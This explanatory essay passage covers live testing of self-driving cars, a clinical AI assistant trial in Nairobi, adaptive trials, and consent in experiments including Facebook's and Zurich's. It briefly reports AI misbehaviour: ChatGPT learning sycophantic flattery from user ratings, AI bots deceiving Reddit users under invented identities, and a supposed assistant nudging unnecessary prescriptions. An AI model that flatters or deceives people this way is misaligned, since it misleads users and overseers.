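The California DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and public service on 24 October but let it keep testing with safety drivers (*DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Two weeks later, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Cruise's staff had known within hours that a car could drag someone it had hit, but the company's silence further delayed detection by the agency that could stop the other cars.

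Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise had deliberately misled regulators. But Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, notes that both Cruise and GM were the firm's clients and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions. Cruise later accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Cruise's written reports one day and ten days after the crash had both omitted the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*.

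### Ways to limit exposure

Simulations and closed tracks don't put the public at risk, but they test only the hazards that someone thinks to include. When Uber's later software avoided the Tempe crash in a simulation, the company already knew which situation to simulate.

A company testing a self-driving car on public roads can put a safety driver in it who is ready to take over. This protection tends to weaken as the software improves, because a driver who rarely has to intervene finds it harder to stay alert. A second person in the car and a camera that detects inattention both help.

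Companies can also restrict where, when and how fast a car drives. Uber's system worked only on mapped routes, and the company ruled out testing in heavy rain and snow but allowed it at night. Lower speeds give the software more time to react and make crashes less severe, because a car at 25 mph has less than a third of the kinetic energy it has at 45 mph.

Like sending a smaller share of traffic to a canary release, testing with a smaller fleet causes less harm per day but collects evidence more slowly.

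### The rules in California and at federal level

California issues permits for self-driving vehicles in stages. Under rules approved in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to offer its vehicles for public use. Each stage requires 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy vehicles, as Fredly (2026) reported in *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*. A robotaxi company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge for rides.

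The 50,000 miles give a company practice but prove little about safety. The robotaxi company Waymo estimates that human drivers in the cities it serves have about 3.8 injury crashes per million miles. At that rate, an average driver would have an 83% chance of driving 50,000 miles without an injury crash. A test car that also had none over that distance could still have a rate of 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate.

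The new rules also let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds and weather conditions, instead of choosing between a full suspension and no action. Companies must report their total mileage and more types of collision, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Since 1 July 2026, police have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

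The main federal controls apply after something has gone wrong. NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report every crash in which someone alleges an injury or an airbag deploys, as well as many minor ones. NHTSA can then investigate, and a defect can lead to a recall. In January 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica. The NTSB, which is also investigating, says the student reported minor injuries.

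In its report on Uber, the NTSB said there were no federal safety standards for automated driving systems. It urged NHTSA to require every company to submit a safety assessment before testing, which was voluntary at the time, and to evaluate each assessment. Mandatory crash reports help detect harm, but they do not stop a company from starting a test with an unsafe car.

### Crash rates in late 2026

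Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The company compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

These figures count crashes regardless of who was at fault. The rates for human drivers come from police reports and official estimates of miles driven, adjusted for the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. Waymo publishes its data, and its method has passed peer review in papers including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues.

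The comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers has weaknesses. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police, a national estimate that may be wrong for these cities. Without this adjustment, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74% lower than the human rate. The figures do not adjust for the time of day, and the human rates exclude motorways. The human rates also include drunk drivers and older cars, so Waymo's advantage over a sober driver in a new car would be smaller.

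Counting crashes instead of crashed vehicles can also make robotaxis look worse than they are. About 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles were reported to US police in 2022. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Results for individual cities are less consistent. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as the exception, but Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there.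 Archer's *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities* (2026) reports that the gap between robotaxis and humans was widest in Phoenix, while Waymo's figures for injury crashes show one of the narrowest gaps there. The overall advantage is well supported, but city rankings seem to depend on which crashes and which human drivers a study includes.

Tesla's record is much shorter. In July 2026 the company said its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without human supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). "Notable" has no standard meaning. Even if it covered every injury crash, drivers who crashed at the human rate Waymo uses for comparison would have a 24% chance of driving that far without one.

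In November, Loynds (2026) wrote in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the company's new Cybercab had been in eight crashes within two months of launch. This count cannot be compared with Waymo's crash rate without the number of miles driven. Motorhead (2026) analyzed federal crash reports in a newsletter post, *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, and found that crashes involving Tesla's robotaxis had risen faster than their mileage. The public evidence does not yet show that Tesla's robotaxis are safer than human drivers.

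### How many miles would show that a car is safe

If people die at a rate of one per 100 million miles, the rule of three gives the distance a car must travel without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher:

**3 × 100 million miles = 300 million miles**

A fleet of 100 cars driving at 25 mph day and night would take almost 14 years to cover this distance. A car as dangerous as a human driver would cause three deaths on average and have only a 5% chance of passing the test. A car twice as safe would have a 22% chance, and even one ten times as safe would have only a 74% chance.

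The company can continue the test after a death, but the distance needed rises to about 474 million miles after one death and about 630 million after two. Waymo's total is close to 300 million miles, but that alone does not settle the question, because the main results combine deaths with serious injuries.

The total also covers many versions of the software. Miles driven by an old version are not, strictly, evidence about a new one, which may have new faults. Waymo assesses each release in advance and writes a document, called a safety case, explaining why it considers the system safe. Its crash statistics can show whether this process has worked so far, but they can't guarantee that the next release is safe.

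### What less severe crashes can show

Less severe crashes are much more common, so comparing their rates takes fewer miles. At the human rates in the table, a car would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious injury, or 800,000 without any injury, to show that it is no worse than human drivers.

It can be hard to drive enough miles in one city to compare self-driving cars reliably with human drivers. Waymo reports no serious-injury crashes in the Atlanta area, a 100% reduction from the human rate, but it has driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without such a crash.

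Counts of less severe crashes are a good substitute for counts of deaths only if the two have similar causes and occur in a stable ratio. Robotaxis may change that ratio, because they avoid some types of crash better than others. Compared with human drivers, Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents in the 18 months before the Tempe death. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, usually from behind. Those crashes did not reveal that the software could fail to recognize a person crossing the road. Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian, and counting minor collisions would not have shown that they might drag someone after a crash. Finding rare faults like these requires simulations, track tests and a search for situations the designers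 overlooked.

### The lives lost by waiting

Human drivers kill people every day, so delaying a safer car also leads to deaths. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and at roughly one death per 100 million miles, about 32,000 people die. If self-driving cars drove a tenth of those miles with 10% fewer deaths per mile, they would prevent about 320 deaths a year.

In *The Enemy of Good*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled the effects over several decades of releasing self-driving cars when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, compared with waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. Early release saved more lives in nearly all of their scenarios, and hundreds of thousands more in some. The benefits begin sooner, and the cars may also improve faster with more experience on the road.

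This argument requires a company to know that its car is 10% safer, which would be hard to establish. Using deaths alone, it would take roughly 75 billion miles of driving, almost 300 times Waymo's total, to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that improvement. Before release, the company would have to rely on simulations and less severe crashes, which may not reveal the faults that kill people. A serious crash can also delay the benefits, as it did when Cruise lost its permits.

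Others object that bystanders never agreed to take part. A passenger chooses to enter a robotaxi, but a pedestrian cannot avoid every test car and may gain nothing from the test. The usual reply is that pedestrians never agreed to share the road with drunk or distracted drivers either. If a robotaxi replaces a more dangerous human driver, the people around it are safer. This reply is strong in Waymo's case, since the company reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians.

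The argument that a self-driving car replaces a journey someone would have made anyway is much weaker for early tests. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in its test cars four months before one of them killed a woman in Tempe, so that car was not replacing anyone's journey. It added a risk to the road in return for a possible future benefit to other people.

The deaths caused by delaying self-driving cars are a good reason to test them on public roads, but they do not justify leaving out protections that take little money or work. To put two people in each car, Uber would have had to run fewer cars or hire more staff. Keeping Volvo's emergency braking took some engineering work, which Uber finished within nine months of the crash.

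## An AI assistant tested in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a language-model assistant called AI Consult to check clinicians' notes and warn of possible errors. The clinician examines the patient and makes every decision. The roles were reversed at Uber, where a safety driver had to notice the software's mistakes and take over within seconds. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports how Penda and OpenAI tested the assistant during ordinary visits. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

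### How the study worked

AI Consult ran on GPT-4o. Each time a clinician finished part of the electronic record, such as the symptoms or the diagnosis, the software sent the notes to the model and showed one of three colours:

- green for no concerns
- yellow for moderate concerns, which the clinician could read or ignore
- red for a danger to the patient, in a pop-up that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

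Even after a red alert, the clinician could leave the plan unchanged.

Penda randomly chose half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics to get the assistant. After some clinicians had left the company, 57 had it and 49 did not. Randomizing by patient would have worked less well, because a clinician who learned from the alerts would also have treated patients assigned to care without the assistant differently. Clinicians with the assistant handled 20,589 visits, and those without it handled 18,990. (These add up to 39,579, but the paper's abstract gives 39,849.) For clinicians without the assistant, Penda ran it in shadow deployment and recorded the alerts they would have seen.

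A panel of 108 doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 visits using the written notes, without knowing which group each visit belonged to. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. The main comparison ran from 1 March to 18 April 2025.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9 to 40.5% |
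| Tests | 10.3% | 1.0 to 18.8% |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9 to 24.2% |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8 to 18.3% |

These are relative reductions. The assistant prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14, which implies that the error rate fell from about 57% to 49%. The raters often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, but random disagreement tends to hide a difference rather than create one. The raters also saw only the notes, which is a more serious weakness. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement, especially in history-taking, may reflect better records rather than better care.

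Patients did not clearly benefit. When Penda phoned them eight days later, 3.8% of the AI group were not feeling better (95% interval 3.3 to 4.4%), compared with 4.3% of the other group (3.7 to 4.9%). Fewer than 40% of patients answered. By the usual formula, a comparison of this size could reliably detect an increase from 4.3% only if the rate reached about 5.3%. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so a harm affecting almost 4,000 patients a year could have gone undetected.

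### Did the clinicians filter out bad advice?

Since February 2024, Penda had used an earlier version of AI Consult that gave advice only when a clinician asked for it. Penda's staff audited 100 random cases and rated none of the advice unsafe, though one case had too little documentation to assess. Trained doctors later reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024 for *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026). They found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 visits (7.8%) and judged 37 of them a major safety concern.

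If the true rate had been 7.8%, an audit of 99 cases would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of finding none, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. Many of the major concerns were matters of judgement, and follow-up found no patient harmed by the advice. Even so, Penda's clean audit was weak evidence of safety.

Clinicians made the decisions, but they still adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%) at least partly. When their own notes contained a safety problem, they fixed it after consulting the assistant only 22% of the time. One likely reason is that the model's advice sometimes supported a mistake clinicians had already written down, and they could follow that advice without changing anything.

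Penda rebuilt the tool for the 2025 study and spent the first month adjusting it in live use. Staff stopped the alerts from recommending tests the clinics lacked, because clinicians who see too many unhelpful warnings start to ignore them. Staff also found that advice arrived too late when many clinicians used the system at once, and cut the average wait to under three seconds.

At first, clinicians with the assistant left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits, about as often as those who could not see the alerts. After Penda added coaching and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues, the share fell to 20%, but stayed at 40% in the other group. Adjusting the tool before the main comparison made that comparison fairer, but patients treated during the month of adjustments had less protection.

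### Two deaths and twelve safety reports

Any member of Penda's staff could file a safety report when a patient suffered harm or narrowly avoided it. The company's quality team reviewed each report and checked what AI Consult had advised. Staff filed twelve reports during the study, five about patients in the group without the assistant and seven about patients in the group with it. Each group had one death.

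In the group without the assistant, a young adult with chest pain and a rapid heartbeat died. AI Consult had generated several red alerts calling for a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but it was running in shadow mode, so the clinician could not see them. In the group with the assistant, an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died during the first month of the study. The software had recommended oxygen, but red alerts did not appear reliably then, and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them.

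Shadow deployment hides a candidate system's correct warnings as well as its mistakes. Penda could have asked a doctor to check some of the hidden alerts. Checking all of them would have been difficult because about 40% of visits in that group ended with an unresolved red alert, but a separate category for immediate danger to life would have been more manageable. Acting on those alerts would have made the comparison slightly less reliable, but that seems a small loss if it might save a life.

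The quality team concluded that AI Consult's advice had not caused harm in any of the reported cases. In three of them, it had failed to suggest a safer course, including one in which a clinician prescribed an unsuitable drug in early pregnancy. With no cases of harmful advice in 20,589 visits, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about one case in 6,900 visits, or 58 a year across Penda.

That limit assumes staff reported every harm, which is unlikely. They filed twelve reports in almost 40,000 visits, while the doctors who read the notes found treatment errors in about half of the visits they rated. Reports were also too rare for a useful comparison, since detecting even a doubling in their rate would have taken about 90,000 visits in each group.

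### The later randomized trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that began at Penda four days after the first study ended. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinicians in 16 clinics. Researchers phoned patients 3 and 14 days after the visit and lost touch with only about 1% of them. A panel of doctors then judged whether the treatment had failed, without knowing which patients' clinicians had used AI Consult.

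Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). But after adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with a 95% interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction changed because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other. The adjusted result is fairer but still compatible with no effect, since its interval ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

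The researchers designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%. Under the same assumptions, it could reliably have detected an increase only if the rate had reached about 3.1%. Fourteen patients in the AI group died or were hospitalized, compared with 17 in the other group. The investigators found no link between these events and the tool, but detecting a modest difference in them would require a trial of more than 100,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

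The panel also judged 42 of 1,000 red alerts to be at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. As in the first study, clinicians with the assistant wrote better notes and treatment plans, but their patients did not clearly do better. Judging AI Consult only by errors in the notes would therefore have made its benefits look more certain than they were.

Other evidence of harm from clinical AI is limited because there have been few trials. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* (Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu, 2025) cites a count of only 86 randomized trials of machine-learning tools worldwide by 2024. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses recent research, including a 2026 randomized trial of chatbots as medical assistants for the public. It concludes that patients should not yet use public chatbots for diagnosis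 or to decide how urgently they need care. Patients who use chatbots this way have no clinician to reject bad advice.

Clinicians who rely on an assistant may also lose skills, and this harm would appear only when the assistant was unavailable. In the first Nairobi study, however, the share of visits in the AI group that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which suggests that clinicians were learning from the tool. But they may partly have learned to write notes that avoided red alerts.

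### Equipoise, monitoring boards and stopping rules

Doctors generally consider a randomized trial ethical only if experts are truly uncertain which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. Otherwise, some patients would get a treatment that their doctors believe is worse. After the first study, TIME quoted Korom as saying that Penda probably wouldn't want its clinicians to go completely without AI Consult. The trial still withheld it from half of them. The uncertainty seems to have been real, since nobody had yet shown that fewer errors in the notes meant healthier patients, and the trial's result was inconclusive.

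A software company rarely has to show equipoise, or real uncertainty among experts about which version is better, before a live test. With the GPT-4o update, users' ratings favoured the new version while some experienced testers distrusted it. That disagreement could have justified a small test that measured flattery, but not giving the update to everyone.

An independent data and safety monitoring board reviews a medical trial while it is running and can recommend changing or stopping it. The second Nairobi trial had a five-person board that included none of the paper's authors. The board held an early review after the first 1,000 patients, and the researchers had to report every serious adverse event to the board within 48 hours of learning about it. In the first study, Penda's own staff reviewed the safety reports, much as company employees do in most live software tests. A board gives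 the decision to people with less interest in the product's success, but they can act only on harms that someone reports.

Researchers also agree in advance on when to stop a trial, so that nobody can end it when the results most favour the product. Under the common Haybittle–Peto rule, a trial stops early for benefit only if chance alone would produce so large an interim difference less than once in 1,000 trials. A rule for stopping because of harm can require weaker evidence, because stopping a safe treatment by mistake usually does less damage than continuing a dangerous one.

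The Nairobi trial had no formal rule for stopping early if AI Consult clearly worked, on the grounds that the tool advised clinicians and did not treat patients itself. The researchers also didn't set a non-inferiority margin, the largest increase in harm they would accept, which is similar to a harm budget. The result would have met a margin of two extra failures per 1,000 patients, but that is much weaker evidence than if they had chosen the margin before seeing the data.

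### A trial that favoured the winning treatment

A trial can protect its patients so well that it convinces few people. Bartlett, Roloff and colleagues (1985), in *Extracorporeal Circulation in Neonatal Respiratory Failure*, tested ECMO (extracorporeal membrane oxygenation), which pumps a baby's blood through an artificial lung. They enrolled newborns whom they expected to have at least an 80% chance of dying. Earlier results had made them reluctant to withhold ECMO from half of the babies, so they used a method called randomized play-the-winner, which works like drawing balls from an urn:

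1. Start with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment.
2. Draw a ball to choose the next baby's treatment, then put it back.
3. Add an ECMO ball if a baby survives on ECMO or dies on conventional treatment. In the opposite cases, add a conventional ball.
4. Stop drawing after adding ten balls of one kind, and use that treatment from then on.

Like Thompson sampling, this method moves patients towards the treatment that is doing better. The first baby got ECMO and survived, while the second got conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball, and every later draw produced an ECMO ball. Eleven babies in total received ECMO, and all survived.

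Bartlett and colleagues concluded that the study proved ECMO's benefit, but only one baby had received the other treatment. If the treatments were equally good and one of the twelve babies was going to die, the chance that it would be the one not given ECMO was one in 12, or about 8%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The evidence is far stronger when the eleven survivors are compared with the expected death rate of 80%, because the chance of all eleven surviving at that rate is about one in 49 million. But the expected rate came from earlier patients, and randomized trials are meant to avoid relying on such comparisons.

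How convincing the result is therefore depends on what the reader believed beforehand. The reanalysis in *Stabilizing Thompson Sampling with Null Hypothesis Bayesian Response-Adaptive Randomization* (2025) gives a 99% probability that ECMO helps if the reader rules out in advance that the treatments are equally good, and 86% if the reader starts with a 50% belief that they are equal.

Doctors still disputed the evidence eleven years later, and *UK collaborative randomised trial of neonatal extracorporeal membrane oxygenation* (1996) gives that dispute as the reason for a new trial. That trial assigned 93 babies to ECMO and 92 to conventional treatment, according to *Efficient randomized-adaptive designs* (2009). Later trials confirmed that ECMO works, and it is now standard. The Michigan method spared some babies the worse treatment, but many others received it in the trials needed to settle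 the question.

The researchers had fixed the stopping rule in advance, but it did not prevent this problem because it did not require a minimum number of patients on each treatment. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledged that starting with two or three balls of each kind would probably have given them more than one control patient. Adaptive trials continued after the controversy. Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, point to later cancer trials, such as I-SPY 2 and BATTLE, that used adaptive assignment successfully, though statisticians still disagree about the approach.

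### Updating clinical AI during a trial

Developers usually freeze a medical AI model before testing it, so the results may apply to a version that is already out of date. The second Nairobi trial evaluated GPT-4o, and its results appeared about four months after OpenAI was due to retire that model from ChatGPT. Rosenthal and colleagues propose "dynamic deployment", in which a system keeps changing during an adaptive clinical trial. Hospitals would continuously monitor patient outcomes, expert reviews and user feedback, and use them to update the model, its instructions, its interface or staff training. The trial would evaluate the whole system, including the people who use it.

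They point out that early-stage drug trials have used a similar method for more than 30 years, using new results to update the rule for assigning patients. The comparison is incomplete because the drug stays the same in those trials. *Clinical Trial Design and Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, a review of clinical trials of AI, warns that an AI update could endanger patients before anyone has validated it.

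Frequent updates also leave little evidence about each version. The Nairobi trial enrolled about 3,300 patients a month. If Penda had changed the model monthly, each version would have had about 1,650 patients, and the trial could have reliably detected an increase in treatment failure only if the rate had almost doubled. Combining the months would show whether the updating process worked on average, but a harmful version could go unnoticed among several good ones.

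A system that learns from feedback can learn bad behavior, as ChatGPT did from its users' ratings. In the first Nairobi study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Korom and colleagues suggest patients judged the visit partly by whether they got the medicine they wanted. An assistant that learned to keep patients from going elsewhere might therefore encourage unnecessary prescriptions.

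Human review of each update would reduce this danger. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* describes an imaging system that retrains in near real time on scans that radiologists have labelled and corrected. It discourages retraining without this supervision. Rosenthal and colleagues accept that continual learning may be too risky for surgical robots and for systems that act without a human. They also expect outcome data to be hard to collect, and note that hospitals often cannot modify the leading companies' models.

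The proposal would allow some dynamic deployments without a control group, on the grounds that a hospital can respond to worsening results without knowing the cause. This is the weakest part of the proposal, because the right response depends on the cause. Restoring the previous version helps if an update made the system worse, but not if results worsened because patients became sicker. Keeping some clinicians on a fixed version would help the hospital tell the difference.

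## Consent and the European rules for real-world testing

Medical researchers normally need each patient's consent, or an ethics committee's permission to proceed without it. Software companies have usually relied on their terms of service, which few users read. This difference caused a public controversy in 2014, after Facebook published the results of an experiment on people who did not know they were taking part.

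### Facebook's altered news feeds

For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed the news feeds of 689,003 users to find out whether emotions spread online. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) describes two parallel experiments. Facebook left out some of the friends' posts that contained positive words in one experiment, and some that contained negative words in the other. Each such post had a 10 to 90% chance of being left out, depending on the user, while control groups lost a similar share of posts at random.

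People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own posts, a difference of 0.02 standard deviations. That change is too small to notice in one person, but Kramer and colleagues argued that it mattered because even tiny effects could alter hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook. Small harms add up across many users in the same way, but the researchers only counted words, so their results cannot show whether anyone became depressed.

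The paper treated each user's acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell University, where Hancock worked, did not put the study through a full ethics review because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After a public outcry, PNAS's *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* raised questions about informed consent and the chance to opt out. The journal accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal rules on human research, but was concerned that the company's methods might not have been fully consistent with the principles behind those rules.

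People who accept general terms give weak consent, because they can't learn from the terms what a test will change, when it will happen or how to leave it.

### AI-written arguments on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, they posted AI-generated replies from dozens of accounts between November 2024 and March 2025. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* gives a total of more than 1,700 comments, in a forum with 3.8 million members.

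For some replies, a second model guessed the other person's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their earlier posts to tailor the argument to them. The bots also took on invented identities, including a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The researchers read each comment before posting it, to keep out harmful content.

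Forum members mark replies that change their minds, and the researchers used these marks to measure persuasion. By this measure, the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, according to a draft paper described by iAfrica. The draft also reported that users never raised concerns that AI might have written the comments. People who don't know about a test can't withdraw from it or report harm, so this one went undetected until the researchers told the moderators.

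iAfrica also reports that the instructions to the models falsely stated that the users had given informed consent. Anthropic's cybersecurity prompts contained a similar mistake when they told Claude that everything it could reach was simulated. In both cases, the testers gave the model a false reason to think its actions were harmless.

404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the university's ethics committee had warned that the study would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but that its advice was not legally binding. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) adds that the university stood by its approval, although the lead researcher received a warning.

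Reddit called the study "improper and highly unethical", according to Ho's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). The company banned the accounts and prepared legal demands. Vice's *AI Chatbots Just Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit* reports that the researchers decided not to publish and the university promised stricter ethics reviews.

The alleged harm was deception and manipulation. Someone might have described a real assault to a bot posing as a survivor. Nobody has published an estimate of how many people suffered lasting distress, and few of the people who replied may have learned that they were replying to bots.

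The researchers argued that their results could help online communities protect themselves from malicious uses of AI, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*. This is a real benefit, and participants who are warned about bots may behave differently. But the moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion with a downloaded copy of the forum, without posting anything there. The Zurich team could have shown AI replies to paid volunteers and told them afterwards which ones came from a model.

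### Do people object to the test or to one of the versions?

Some researchers think people judge experiments unfairly. A company can change its product for every user without asking anyone and attract little criticism, but if it gives the same change to half of its users to find out whether it works, critics may accuse it of treating people as lab rats. Yet the test exposes fewer people and produces evidence that could protect the rest.

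Michelle Meyer and colleagues tested this idea in 2019. Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous* describes their 16 studies, which had 5,873 participants. Each participant read about a leader who imposed policy A on everyone, imposed policy B on everyone, or ran an A/B test before choosing. Participants then rated how appropriate the leader's decision was.

In one story, a hospital director wants doctors to follow safety precautions and can print them either on badges or on a poster. Participants rated testing the two options against each other as less appropriate than adopting either one. Marginal Revolution's *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (2019) points to another story, in which a doctor chooses between two unnamed drugs. Participants had no reason to prefer Drug A or Drug B, but they still rated the test lower. This makes it less likely that they disliked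 the first test because some patients would miss out on the option they preferred.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that the result came from a statistical error. Suppose half of the participants would rate the badge 5 and the poster 3, and the other half would do the reverse. Each policy then averages 4. If everyone rates the test as low as the policy they like less, the test averages 3. It appears less popular than both policies, although nobody objects to testing as such. Each person's rating of the test should instead be compared with their lower rating of the two policies. They made this correction for seven of the original paper's nine scenarios, and the aversion disappeared in all seven.

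*Critical Condition* reports six studies in which participants judged corporate policies and experiments testing those policies. When participants found every policy in an experiment acceptable, they also accepted the experiment, even if it involved deception, unequal outcomes and no consent. When they found one of the policies unacceptable, they also rejected the experiment, but less strongly than the policy.

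Meyer's group then had each participant rate both policies and the experiment, which avoids the statistical problem. Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, ran five such studies with 1,955 participants. Many people disapproved of an experiment although they approved of both policies in it. This evidence is more direct, so some aversion to experiments probably exists, but the disagreement suggests that it depends heavily on the scenario. All these studies measured opinions about short descriptions, and people might react differently to a test on themselves.

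In both famous scandals, critics objected to something they would also have rejected as a general policy, so neither is a good example of irrational aversion to experiments. Few people would want Facebook to hide friends' happy posts from all its users, or want a forum full of bots that pretend to be assault survivors.

The argument is stronger for an ordinary A/B test between two acceptable versions of a chatbot. If companies are criticized for running such a test but not for launching without one, they have a reason to skip it. In the earlier example of a faulty chatbot that takes three days to withdraw, skipping the test would raise the number of extra harms from 30 to 3,000. But a company that already suspects one version is dangerous can't use this argument, since giving that version to anyone would be wrong.

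### What the European Union requires

The EU's AI Act requires consent for some live tests. Article 60 applies when a company wants to test a high-risk system on real people before putting it on the market. It covers tests outside regulatory sandboxes, which are testing programmes that a public authority supervises.

One group of high-risk systems is intended for sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, border control and policing. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, extended Article 60 to AI in certain regulated products, including medical devices and toys.

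| Condition | Rule under Article 60 |
|---|---|
| Plan | The company describes the aims, methods, places, people, duration and monitoring |
| Approval | A national authority decides, and 30 days of silence counts as approval unless national law rules that out |
| Registration | The company enters the test in an EU database, where it gets an identification number |
| Time limit | Six months, plus six more if the company notifies the authority and explains why |
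| Consent | Participants agree beforehand, after receiving clear information |
| Withdrawal | Participants can leave at any time without giving a reason and have their personal data deleted |
| Reversibility | People can effectively reverse and disregard the system's outputs |
| Supervision | Qualified staff oversee the test, and the authority can inspect it without warning |
| Serious incidents | The company reports them and immediately reduces the danger, or else suspends or ends the test |
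| Liability | The company is liable for damage under existing EU and national law |

The authority can also suspend a test, end it or make the company change it, under Article 76 of the EU AI Act (2024).

Reversibility is the most valuable of these conditions, because a loss budget is worst at handling harm that cannot be undone. The time limit is much weaker. Article 60 sets no maximum number of participants and no harm budget, so a large test could do great damage within six months. An authority could require a participant limit and a harm budget before it approves a plan, but the article does not oblige it to.

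A new Article 60a covers tests of cars, aircraft and, since the amendments, machinery. Each member state can choose whether to allow these tests, and the company must agree a plan with the national authority, whose silence does not count as agreement. Article 60a repeats the rules on consent, withdrawal, time limits, incidents and liability. It leaves out the rule on reversibility, presumably because a car's failure to brake cannot be reversed. These tests can therefore do irreversible harm, and protection against it has to come mainly from the plan and from other laws, such as those on road-test permits.

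### What participants must know

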